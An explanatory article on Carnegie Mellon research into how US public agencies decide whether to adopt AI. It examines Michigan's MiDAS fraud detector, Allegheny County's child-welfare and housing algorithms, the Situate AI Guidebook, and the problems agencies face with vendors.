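# Ken Holstein's research on how public agencies decide about AI, and the Situate AI Guidebook

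## Why the decision to build a public-sector AI tool matters

Ken Holstein researches human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University. He and his colleagues study how public agencies in the United States decide whether to build, buy or use artificial intelligence, and who gets a say. These federal, state, county and city agencies run services such as child welfare, housing and health care. In 2024 this work produced the Situate AI Guidebook, a set of questions for an agency to discuss before it commits to an AI tool. The Guidebook is based on the claim that many public-sector AI projects fail because of choices made before any code existed, and that agencies have no regular way of examining those choices.

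Most of the argument comes from three studies. Tzu-Sheng Kuo and Hong Shen were co-first authors of the earliest, a 2023 study of what unhoused people and frontline workers, the staff who deal with them directly, thought of a housing algorithm. Anna Kawakami, also at Carnegie Mellon, led the two from 2024, an interview study with agency officials and the guidebook, which she wrote with Amanda Coston of Microsoft Research and with Haiyi Zhu, Hoda Heidari and Holstein of Carnegie Mellon. Holstein is a senior author of all three. In an interview, *Emerging Trends in HCI with Ken Holstein*, he says he focuses on social, creative and care-based work, where he expects people always to have a role. The case for questioning AI proposals early comes from the joint papers, so their authors share the credit for it.

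### What the software does and why agencies want it

A decision-support system gives a worker a prediction, score or recommendation to use in a decision about a person or a case. Officially, the worker still decides. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, describes risk scoring as already widespread in government decision making. In child welfare alone, the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, lists similar tools in Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties in its review *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024). Agencies' interest in AI goes back to at least 2018. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, cite a survey from that year in which 83% of agency leaders were "willing or able" to adopt new AI tools, though this figure doesn't separate willingness from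 ability.

Agencies have respectable reasons for building AI tools. Staff who take calls at Allegheny's child-maltreatment hotline make more than 80 screening decisions a day, and before the county had a tool, different screeners handled similar cases differently. Erin Dalton, who directs the department, objects in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* to asking workers to make some 15,000 such decisions a year on "incredibly imperfect information". Software is supposed to read all the records every time and weigh them the same way.

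Before anyone can build a public-sector AI tool, somebody has to decide what problem it should address and what it should predict or optimize. Researchers call this problem formulation. It is hard because the thing an agency cares about, such as harm to a child, rarely appears in a database, so the designers pick a proxy outcome, a measurable event that stands in for it. They may also pick a problem that the staff do not have. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a job placement project in which the data scientists were determined to predict who would stay unemployed for a long time, while the caseworkers wanted quite different kinds of help.

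A team can in principle change its mind later, but Kawakami and colleagues argue in the guidebook paper that teams leave questions about data and feasibility until late, when they have put too much into the idea to drop it. They cite Michigan and Allegheny County as examples, of which Michigan is the clearer.

### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The state was short of money, and finding fraud looked like a way to both save money and raise it. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) describes $3 billion of state spending cuts, the $3.8 billion the agency owed the federal government in 2010, and an audit that found the agency had failed to collect fraud penalties for over three years.

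Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of a federal appeals ruling, describes how MiDAS worked. The system compared a claimant's records and, where they disagreed, sent an online multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain what had raised the flag. If the claimant failed to answer or ticked any affirmative answer, the system entered a finding of fraud, which no human reviewed. Benefits stopped immediately, and the agency sought to recover the money plus a fourfold penalty.

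One especially damaging rule took the wages employers reported for each quarter and spread them evenly over its weeks. A person might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other eight. The system would count $500 in wages for each of the thirteen weeks, so an honest claimant would appear to have hidden two months of pay.

The guidebook paper reports that over 90% of the tool's flags were false, and that the agency noticed this only after more than two years, when hundreds of thousands of people had been affected, and then stopped using the tool. The official record supports the general account but shows that most of the details are inaccurate.

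The 90% figure comes from a partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported at the time. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the state had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those, or 93%. The rate fell once the agency had reviewed the rest. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, which works out to about 70% overall. The fraud allegations over the whole period involved 49,910 people.

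Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made automatic fraud decisions for 22 months, from October 2013 to August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The state gave up the automatic decisions but kept MiDAS, the system that had made them. It did not choose a contractor to replace MiDAS until 2022, according to the agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022). The benefits half of the new system was still due later in 2026, according to a bulletin the agency published that year, *MiUI Unemployment Update*.

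The gap between 85% and 44% is perhaps an argument for putting a human in the loop, although the cases that reached an investigator may have differed from the start. But 44% is still a very high error rate for staff-handled cases. In a batch of these cases that the agency had reviewed by May 2017, wage averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, and an investigator who trusts a wrong weekly wage figure will repeat the mistake. By August the agency was giving another explanation, that in most reversals the claimant had received money that was not due but had not meant to defraud anyone. The two explanations do not fit together very well, but under either one, better code would not have solved the problem, because MiDAS detected disagreements between records and fraud requires intent.

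Uninformative notices and aggressive collection made the errors far more costly, so problem formulation does not explain everything that went wrong here. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and lost his tax refund the following June. The agency declared its findings void in September 2015. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held four to three that claimants like him could sue the state for damages. A $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people followed in January 2024.

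### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County is a harder case to judge. Since August 2016, its hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on reports that mostly concern neglect; allegations of physical or sexual abuse go through a separate process. The developers built the original model from nearly 77,000 past referrals and 800 items of administrative data. It gives a score from 1 to 20 for the estimated chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. A call screener reads the score beside the allegation and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides whether to investigate. The software defaults to an investigation at the highest scores, and to no investigation at low scores if all the children are seven or older. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. Investigators never see the score.

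Allegheny County DHS has already corrected one error of problem formulation. The first version of its tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again (re-referral). The agency dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, such as repeated calls from a neighbour with a grudge. Removal is a more reliable proxy, but it records what an agency and a judge did, which is not quite the same as what happened to the child.

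The guidebook paper goes further, listing the tool among the failures on the ground that it worsened bias against Black and disabled people. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group reached a similar conclusion in *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023). An Associated Press story in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reported several civil rights complaints and said Justice Department attorneys had urged people to formally submit their concerns about disability bias.

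The county rejects the charge and has reasonable grounds for doing so. Before the tool was introduced, staff dismissed 27% of the highest-risk reports and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Two outside ethicists concluded that, because the tool was more accurate, declining to use it would raise ethical problems of its own, and the county agreed in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017). On race, the county relies chiefly on a 2023 study by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan. They estimated that, for the highest-risk reports, the tool cut the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Screeners also don't follow the score blindly. When a glitch produced wrong scores in the first year, their decisions matched the correct scores,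 which they could not see, more closely than the wrong ones on the screen.

Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein were on the team that developed the tool, so their evaluation is not independent. Their numbers could still be right, and *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, also found that access to an algorithm reduced unwarranted racial disproportion in investigations, in that case among low-risk children. The 27% and 48% figures seem weaker because decisions that depart from a statistical estimate of risk count as mistakes, and whether that estimate measures the right thing is part of the dispute. The word "doomed" describes MiDAS much better than it describes this tool.

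### What the child-welfare workers said

Holstein and his colleagues came to the subject through this same hotline, and published several studies of it in 2022. The county let them observe the work, which they note is rare. For one of these studies, Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at work. The tool was still a source of tension after half a decade. How much workers relied on it depended on what they knew about a family that the data did not contain, what they believed the model could do, and pressure from the organization. It also depended on their awareness that the model predicted something other than what they were trying to decide.

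According to the county's own summary of that study, screeners did not know which data went into the score or how the model weighted them. Some reran the model with slightly altered inputs to work out its logic, and one asked a researcher to explain the system. Some felt pressure to follow the score and thought managers discounted their feedback.

Another 2022 paper, led by Hao-Fei Cheng and Logan Stapleton, compared workers' decisions with decisions made by the tool alone. The comparison is hypothetical, since the county says it never fully automates these decisions. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). Investigating every child the tool rated high-risk would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white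 children, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The researchers' plain-language account, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), quotes a worker who thought a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

This finding and the county's claim that the tool reduces disparities can both be right, because they rest on different comparisons. The county compares workers before and after the tool was introduced, while the Carnegie Mellon group compares workers who have the tool with the tool alone. The group's corrected data also show that the overall gap barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 afterwards, though the group distrusts before-and-after comparisons here.

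In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers. In the rerun, it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better. They also objected more fundamentally to scoring screeners on the outcome the model predicts, which they compared to judging a player "at a game they are not actually playing".

Newer evidence mostly fits this picture. Wildeman studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, noticed extreme ones, and explained away disagreements with the algorithm by saying it relied on old data and lacked context. They seldom changed a decision to match a score. But they showed no sign of opposing algorithms on principle, so fear of technology is a poor explanation for the friction.

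The group also listened to people outside the agency. Stapleton led seven discussion groups with 35 participants, including parents, attorneys and social workers. Many saw predictive tools as more surveillance, thought families could use the money better, and wanted affected families to have more say over such technology. The county replied that the concerns did not appear justified and that nobody had shown participants the evidence on racial gaps. That is a fair response to the claims of bias, but it doesn't address whether to spend money on prediction at all, which an agency can only really consider before spending it.

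### Why most toolkits arrive late

Researchers and companies have produced many "responsible AI" toolkits, meaning checklists, templates and software for catching ethical problems. Most are designed for systems that someone has already decided to build. A model card, for example, is a structured document that records a model's intended uses, pitfalls and test results. It is useful to developers and prospective buyers, but it can't be completed until there is a model to describe.

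Two other instruments can be used earlier. An AI impact assessment documents a project, evaluates its possible effects and assigns responsibility for them. Some organizations complete one at the design stage, others after launch. The Data Ethics Decision Aid helps Dutch government staff work through the ethics of a data project while it is still a proposal. In the guidebook paper, Kawakami and colleagues object to the purpose of these two instruments rather than their timing. They say neither is meant to get people with different jobs and interests to debate whether the project has the right problem or the right solution.

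Who does AI ethics work matters as much as when they do it. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits chosen from 57 candidates. Most treated ethics as technical work for individual technical practitioners, even where the same toolkit called for wider involvement. Few gave any guidance on how to involve other people, or on what to do when someone who has a concern is less powerful than the person trying to meet a deadline. Wong and colleagues picked their sample for variety and collected it in 2021, so it can't be used to estimate what share of today's toolkits have this fault. Still, a screener who knows that a model predicts the wrong thing would get little help from a toolkit written for the model's developer.

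*Humans in the Loop* (2025), from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), also holds that the most effective way to limit harm from algorithmic decisions is to consider first whether an algorithm is appropriate. Getting agencies to do this is difficult. Wong and colleagues warn that making another toolkit will not be enough, since organizations also have to use it, and the guidebook paper cites research suggesting that few do. Holstein and his colleagues responded with co-design, a research method in which the people who will use or be affected by something help to design it. They worked with agency leaders, developers, frontline workers, and community advocates from outside groups that represent people affected by public services. They hoped that agencies would be more likely to use a process that their own staff had helped to write.

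## What workers and unhoused people said about a housing algorithm

A year before the guidebook came out, the group used co-design to study an algorithm already in use, which ranks people without housing for a US county's limited supply of supported homes. In *Understanding Frontline Workers’ and Unhoused Individuals’ Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Shen and colleagues (2023) give it a pseudonym, the Housing Allocation Algorithm, but they describe it by citing Allegheny County's own documents about the Allegheny Housing Assessment. The department that runs the Assessment also scores child-welfare referrals in Pittsburgh.

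### How the algorithm ranks people

A person with nowhere to live contacts the county's intake office, Allegheny Link, or meets an outreach worker from its field unit. The worker asks a few questions to check eligibility, then presses a button. The software pulls the person's records, excluding race, from a county data warehouse that covers areas including jail, courts, health care, child welfare and past shelter stays.

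The version that Kuo and colleagues studied used these records to estimate how likely three events were over the next 12 months if the person stayed unhoused: four or more emergency room visits, a mental health inpatient stay paid for by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and a jail booking. These events are proxy outcomes for the harm of staying homeless. According to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024), the software turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, groups and adds the three scores, and converts the total to a final score from 1 to 10. A higher score means a higher estimated risk and a better place on housing programs' waiting lists.

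The county ranks people because it has too little housing. In 2019 it assessed more than 2,000 eligible households and had about 800 units to offer, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). In August 2020 the algorithm replaced a flawed questionnaire used in much of the country. The interview took about 45 minutes and included questions on whether applicants had exchanged sex for money or run drugs. The county worried that people in a crisis would relive bad experiences or give inaccurate answers. The questionnaire also predicted poorly and tended to give white applicants higher scores than Black ones.

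Workers can get around a score in two ways. They can give an alternative assessment, a shorter questionnaire that produces its own score from 1 to 10. Staff use it when the county has held a person's records for less than 90 days, or when a worker thinks the first score misrepresents the person. The higher of the two scores counts. If both scores seem wrong, the worker can file a prioritization request and argue for the applicant, though this is rare.

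### Eight comic strips

Kuo and colleagues wanted to discuss the algorithm's design with people who might have trouble reading or not know terms such as "training data". They adapted comicboarding, a method in which participants help complete a partly finished comic strip. Their eight strips follow Jamie, a housing applicant whose gender is not stated. Each strip covers one stage of building an AI system: problem formulation, task definition, data curation, model definition, training, testing, deployment and feedback.

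The first panels of a strip described a choice the county had faced. A blank panel followed with an open question, such as which events the computer should consider when it calculates risk. After the participant answered, the researcher shared a few anonymized answers from the other groups, so an unhoused person could disagree with a county worker without facing one. The researcher then revealed what the county had chosen. The problem formulation strip came last, when participants understood the system, and its final panel was left open. The researchers took the facts from the county's technical reports and checked the strips with the county.

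Twenty-one people took part: four county workers from the field unit, five staff of non-profit service providers, and twelve people who had experienced homelessness, five of whom were unhoused at the time. Each met individually with a researcher, for 108 minutes on average, and received $60. The researchers found the unhoused participants through workers and providers who already knew them. This was a sensible precaution, but it probably means that few participants avoided services altogether, and people who do so turned out to be central to the criticism of the algorithm.

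### What the score measures

Some participants objected to ranking people at all. They thought of housing as a right and wanted the county to build more of it, or to help people before they became homeless. Moon and Guha (2026) show in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that when an agency serves people strictly in order of rank, relative gaps between groups can grow without limit as resources shrink. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 50 of the first and 10 of the second in the top tier. With 130 places, everyone in the top tier and half of the rest get one, so the agency serves 75% of the first group and 55% of the second. With 60 places, it serves 50% and 10%. The model is deliberately simple, but it suggests that the same ranking can widen relative gaps between groups as housing gets scarcer. It doesn't show that another rule would do more for the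 people in most danger.

Others accepted that somebody has to rank applicants but disliked who this ranking put first. A formerly unhoused man thought it favoured people who cause trouble for others over people who suffer inwardly. One service provider suspected the county of "measuring more financial cost to systems that have power" than harm to people. All three events cost public bodies money. The county regards them as signs of harm, and it has some evidence for this. The tenth of applicants with the highest predicted risk were about twice as likely as the rest to die within 12 months. Both views can be true, since the same person can cost public bodies money and be in danger.

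The same provider suggested judging the tool by what happened to clients, such as whether they stayed housed. The county's own figures later supported the critics on this point. The table shows the chance that each tool ranks a person who later had the event above a person who did not. Random ranking would score 0.50.

| Event within 12 months | Old questionnaire | 2020 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
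|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health inpatient stay | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Jail booking | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Further homelessness | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The 2020 algorithm was clearly better than the questionnaire at predicting the three events it was built to predict, but hardly better than chance at predicting homelessness. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that the 2020 tool had not effectively prioritized the people at highest risk of homelessness. In the 2025 version, future homelessness makes up half the score. The county says it made this change because of evidence that these housing programs prevent further homelessness, so the study may not have influenced it.

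Even with the new version, only 16% of the applicants who become homeless again within a year score 10. Of those who score 10, 58% become homeless again in that time, compared with 32% of all applicants. The update also worsens a problem raised by one participant, a provider, who had argued that a 25-year-old woman newly alone on the street is in more danger than someone with years of experience there, yet would score near the bottom. Under the update, women fall from 30% to 23% of the single adults who score 10, because men are more likely to become homeless again. The county keeps separate beds for people fleeing domestic violence, which covers part of the danger the provider described.

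### People who stay away from services

Emergency room visits are an imperfect proxy, much like removals in child welfare. County workers expected that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. One worker also said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need", and described a person who had gone to the emergency room every week, stopped going, and turned out to have moved into a tent, probably in worse health than before.

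Participants had reasons for avoiding medical care. One man went to hospital in severe pain and left after staff had searched him three times. A woman said that doctors missed her cancer because they assumed she wanted opioids. *AI Failure Cards* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the same algorithm, adds the cost of emergency care and distrust of psychiatric hospitals. Other people have little data on file because they are young, newly homeless or new to the county, or because they use free clinics and street medics whose records never reach the data warehouse.

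One man with a diagnosis of schizophrenia had lived in abandoned houses for two years, yet he received a low score of three. Avoiding services can lower a score like his in two ways. First, the algorithm estimates risk from past records, and a man who avoids hospitals and the police generates few new ones. Second, it predicts contact with institutions, such as emergency room visits. If he is not going to visit an emergency room next year, a low estimate is correct, however ill he is. Better data would help with the first problem but not the second.

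The county's data quality check might not catch him either. According to Cheng and colleagues, the check is whether the warehouse has had an identity number for the person for at least 90 days, so an old, nearly empty file passes. Kuo and colleagues do not say what this man's records contained, so avoidance is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the three. His outreach worker filed a prioritization request for him and described it as hard work.

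Records also go out of date. One woman had first needed help as a former foster child with no family, and now needed it because she was too ill to work. She had phoned the county to update her details but reached nobody. In *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in Toronto, where they interviewed 31 staff and observed 21 for about 60 hours. Workers there update a client's information as the client comes to trust them and as circumstances change, which limits what a model can predict from a single snapshot. Moon and colleagues see more promise in the city's repeated, broader assessments of what a client needs.

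Participants had the same worry about the model itself, because it had learned from an earlier period. They were right that it was dated. Even after an update in November 2020, its training records ended in September 2019, and the county did not update it again until 2025. This seems to have done little harm. On newer records, the old model still predicted jail bookings and emergency room visits about as well as its replacement, though the comparison slightly favors the old model because the replacement gives those events less weight.

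### Overriding the score

The county promises that Link staff can always bring a case to a conference if the score does not fit what the applicant has told them. But a field unit worker told Kuo and colleagues that when the worker disagreed with a score, the only other option was the alternative assessment, and "we're really not supposed to do that". Both accounts could be accurate, since the promise covers intake staff and this worker did outreach. Like the screeners at the child-welfare hotline, these workers did not know how the software weighed its data. The developers had apparently told their supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage".

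The county has a reason to limit the alternative assessment. The higher of an applicant's two scores counts, so taking the assessment can never hurt them, and Cheng and colleagues found that people with low scores usually gained from it. It also relies on what applicants say about themselves, and one participant admitted to getting in by being "a really good test taker". Among people who had both scores, the two showed no correlation. Two measures of the same risk would be expected to correlate, but staff give the alternative assessment mostly to people whose records they already distrust, which may partly explain the result.

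Participants wanted workers to have the final say and to be trained in when to use that authority. By the follow-up, some workers and providers had found their own ways to contest scores. They raised scores they doubted at case conferences, and a few had written their own assessment sheet, with questions meant to identify dangers that hospital counts miss.

### Whether the algorithm should consider race

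Participants disagreed about leaving race out of the algorithm. One service provider asked how the county could call a tool equitable if it ignored the discrimination Black people face every day. An unhoused participant who identified as African-American thought race should not matter, since anyone can end up on the street.

Cheng and colleagues later examined the effects using 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022. The algorithm gave Black and white applicants similar scores, but the gap in who got a place in a housing program did not close. Before the change, 17.6% of white applicants and 14.5% of Black applicants got a place. Afterward, 23.3% and 19.5% did. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had led the tool's development, which makes this unflattering result fairly credible, though the pandemic makes any before-and-after comparison uncertain.

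The racial gap was mainly among people who took the alternative assessment. White applicants were twice as likely to take it, largely because the county held less data on them, and 30.0% of the white applicants who took it got a place, compared with 15.4% of the Black applicants. Some of this reflects eligibility rules, such as those on chronic homelessness, and the numbers are small. Still, it weakens the case for letting workers override the algorithm more freely, because doing so might help the man in the abandoned houses but also widen the gap.

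### What else the data could do

Several participants thought the county was using its data for the wrong purpose. Unhoused people suggested that the county could use its extensive data about them to point them to other services they qualified for. A county worker wondered why applicants had to repeat the same painful story to one office after another when the county already had it on file. A provider wanted the county to first fix the federally required database of homeless services, which the provider considered archaic. These proposals would use software for clerical work rather than to predict what would happen to people.

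They also wanted people to keep getting help after being scored. One county worker said some people who scored 10 had a traumatic time in programs with too little support, where they had gone because those programs had more openings. A better ranking would not create more openings in programs with enough support.

### Can people without AI training criticize an AI system?

Kuo and colleagues conclude that workers and unhoused people can give useful feedback on the algorithm if someone explains it properly. County workers described considerable doubt about this within the county, and one expected unhoused people to have views on housing programs but not on the algorithm. The interviews mostly support the researchers' conclusion. Participants named specific proxies, specific gaps in the records, and the people those gaps would hurt. Where the county's figures allow a check, participants were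 right about homelessness and about the old training data, though not about how much the old data mattered.

The findings call for some caution, because much of the sharpest criticism of the proxies came from the nine participants, out of 21, who worked in homeless services. They lacked AI training but had professional knowledge of those services. It is also unclear how much the comic strips contributed, since the researchers acknowledge that nobody has compared them with ordinary interviews. Before launch, the county held five focus groups with homeless clients and presented the tool to providers and others. People in these meetings, which used no comics, worried about applicants with too few records and about records that didn't tell the whole story. The county cites the alternative assessment and the case conferences as its answer to these concerns.

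People may have been held back more by not being asked for input than by not understanding the algorithm. One provider recalled that under the old questionnaire, people could propose new questions at least once a year. Workers and providers remembered sessions introducing the algorithm but no follow-up once it was running.

Neither the original study nor the follow-up shows how often the algorithm misjudges people. Kuo and colleagues recorded what 21 people in one county believed. Tang and colleagues started from 45 accounts of harm that two local practitioners had gathered through their own contacts. They sorted these into seven kinds of failure, wrote an invented story on a card for each, and discussed the cards with 22 people: 11 with experience of homelessness, eight workers and providers, and three policy advocates. Participants readily recognized the failures, but they had already seen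 them described on the cards. The follow-up is more useful for the remedies participants proposed. One worker suggested counting visits from street medics in the same way as hospital visits, since the medics already keep notes. An advocate wanted impact assessments or audits when a government buys software.

Hong Shen's team has since adapted the approach for other places. According to the Block Center for Technology and Society's *CommunityAI*, social work students in Pittsburgh are learning to use it, and work with a mental health nonprofit in New Jersey produced PeerCoPilot, a chatbot that helps support workers draw up plans and check whether clients qualify for benefits. This is closer to the clerical help participants in Pittsburgh had asked for.

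People who run homeless services seem more open to algorithms than people who depend on those services. For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 policymakers in Los Angeles, who welcomed the idea of using AI to match people with housing, provided the tool was thoughtfully designed and worked alongside human decision-makers. Allegheny County could describe its own tool in much the same way. But the policymakers disagreed about how to design such a tool, and most of the complaints in Pittsburgh were about the design.

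## How agency officials decide about AI

Workers and unhoused people in Pittsburgh criticized the housing algorithm in detail, but other people had decided to build it. Research on public-sector AI, including much of the group's own, had mostly asked people who use the software or live with its results. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed the officials who decide whether an agency builds, buys or drops an AI tool. They were following the anthropologist Laura Nader, who in 1972 called on her field to "study up", meaning to study people with the power to shape social systems and norms.

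The researchers searched for state, county and city agencies that were using AI in human services, considering it, or had given it up. They found 19 and wrote to leaders at each. Four replied and three took part. Contacts at those three determined whom the researchers could meet. The 16 participants were six agency leaders, six research and development staff who built or evaluated AI tools, two frontline leaders and two frontline workers. The guidebook drew on an overlapping set of interviews.

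Each 90-minute session combined an interview with a design exercise in which participants used a shared online board to list what an agency should consider before adopting an AI tool. People asked about current practice seldom mention the obstacles to something their agency has never tried, such as involving the public, but they do when asked to imagine trying it. The frontline participants skipped most of the interview because they had played no part in deciding whether to build or deploy AI.

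The researchers labeled the 16 hours of recordings with 506 codes, short tags for what a speaker was describing. They grouped these into 52 themes, then 17, then three. The final themes are the agency's power relations with people inside it, with institutions above it such as courts and vendors, and with the communities below it.

### Disagreement inside the agency

A manager of AI developers told the researchers that one agency built a tool to score reports of possible child maltreatment, much as Allegheny County did, but never used it because a director objected. The director, who belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent, had once been called into child services and wondered how the tool would have affected the family. The manager thought it would have helped, because it would have rated the family as very low risk.

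Only the manager's account of this story is available, and nobody can check what the tool would have done. The story shows that an agency can stop a tool before launch, though here the outcome depended on who happened to be in charge. Several participants said that winning over other leaders was one of their biggest obstacles, and that leaders of the same agency had held opposite views of AI over the years. The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration even when AI tools fail* reports what looks like the opposite, that such projects often continue because the arguments for them are so compelling that it is hard to declare the tools nonfunctional. Both findings can be true, since a director may easily stop a project that most people could not.

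One member of a research and development team would not have used algorithms for such decisions at all. This person had complained for years that the agency chose outcomes that mattered to itself, such as federal targets, over outcomes that mattered to the people it served. "This seems to be all about us," the staff member would say, and colleagues were tired of hearing it. Such views were uncommon among leaders and developers, and much of the paper's evidence of dissent at that level comes from this one person. The evidence is still enough to support Kawakami and colleagues' modest claim that people within an agency have different opinions about AI.

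Leaders and developers believed that frontline workers had the most doubts about AI. They thought this was because workers did not understand the technology, had absorbed a "mystique" about machine learning from the media, or feared that software would replace them. One developer complained that the fear persisted however often the team explained that the tool only informed decisions. Another hoped to win workers over by applying the usual tests of accuracy and fairness to human decisions, to show workers that the way they made decisions was also a kind of algorithm.

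Frontline staff raised other concerns, including the work of entering data. One worker who had piloted a tool resented hearing that it only required people to "push a button". The quality of a prediction depends on the underlying records, which someone has to enter consistently even though offices have different priorities about what to record. At another agency, a researcher had warned that a new tool would add to this work. Colleagues suggested software that would fill in the fields automatically, but the developers could not build it because they did not control the data-entry system.

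Frontline workers also thought the agency consulted them too late. Developers asked frontline leaders whether the most heavily weighted variables made sense, and asked workers to pilot the nearly finished tool. By then, others had already decided what the model would predict and whether workers could depart from its predictions. The pilots produced little criticism. One worker said that colleagues ran the tool without really evaluating it, perhaps because they were short of time, did not want to insult the developers, or did not know what feedback the developers wanted.

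The paper's most striking finding is that workers' worries differ from what leaders think they are, but the evidence for this is thin. It rests on four frontline participants, apparently all from one agency, whom a contact there selected. The leaders were describing whole workforces, and some of those workers may well fear for their jobs. In the abstract of an earlier conference version, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023) blamed "impoverished understandings of frontline workers' concerns." The 2024 abstract omits that phrase, which seems wise given the limited evidence.

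Still, the finding is probably broadly right. The hotline screeners and housing workers in Pittsburgh had also raised specific complaints about data, proxies and their own discretion, and Wildeman's caseworkers showed no opposition to algorithms on principle. The finding may even understate the problem, since people chosen by their employer have some reason to soften their criticism.

A later study found different divisions inside an agency. In *Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector through AI-driven Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Mahroof, Weerakkody and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 operational managers and analysts at one large public institution. They found tensions among the managers, the analysts who served the whole organization, and "hybrid" analysts who had both technical skill and knowledge of the institution. The hybrids were gaining influence, and the researchers want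 agencies to depend on them less. The findings support the general point that AI projects divide the people inside an agency, but the study didn't test whether leaders misread frontline workers. The findings also suggest a problem with getting workers and developers to talk to each other more, since the few people who can translate between them may gain a good deal of power.

### Vendors and contracts

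Two of the agencies built AI tools themselves. The complaints about vendors came from a city government that relied on procurement, or buying from outside companies. It had bought an AI tool that rated the condition of roads. A council member noticed that investment based on the scores was going to some of the city's wealthiest neighborhoods. When the city asked the vendor to explain, it was told the information was proprietary, so it could not tell whether the model was skewed or the roads in those neighborhoods really were worse.

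A better contract might have helped, but city staff said they have to write it before the tool exists, when it is hard to know what information they will later need. If they ask for too much, the vendor can sell to a less demanding customer. Companies had told one official that "it is not profitable to be ethical".

Vendors add some AI through updates to software the city already has, without a new contract and often without notice, so one of the city's projects was to find out where it was using AI. Staff also feared depending on a vendor for so long that nobody at the city would understand how its own services worked. They wanted vendors to share liability for lawsuits over their tools, and they wanted a rating or certification system that agencies could use to warn each other about bad vendors.

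All of this comes from one city, and every quotation about vendors in the paper comes from the same official. Johnson, Silva and colleagues provide better evidence in a newer study, *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, which covers seven US cities and focuses on purchasing. They interviewed 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves. Hoda Heidari worked on both studies, and both keep their cities anonymous, so the samples could overlap.

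Their employees gave similar accounts. Vendors refused to say whether they would train their models on city data, or how accurate a tool was for different demographic groups. One city that was struggling to reach a vendor discovered that its contract limited it to five support calls. Some vendors behaved well. One was frank about the limits of its autonomous drones, which helped a city decide where not to fly them. But Johnson and colleagues heard many more accounts of vendors being unhelpful. Getting an answer did not always help. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for a standard measure of statistical fit and having no idea whether the number they gave was good.

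The newer study also suggests that cities have some power over AI vendors. In one city, a policy required every AI purchase to pass a review. When a vendor told the city's IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she refused to buy the product. Another city stopped paying for Zoom because of concerns about its AI notetaker. Elsewhere, reviewers had no authority to block a purchase, and purchases went ahead even when tools failed the city's own standards. A city's leverage therefore depends partly on whether it has given anyone the authority to reject a purchase. That authority helps less with tools a city already has, because contracts are hard to break and AI features can be hard to switch off in software that everyone needs.

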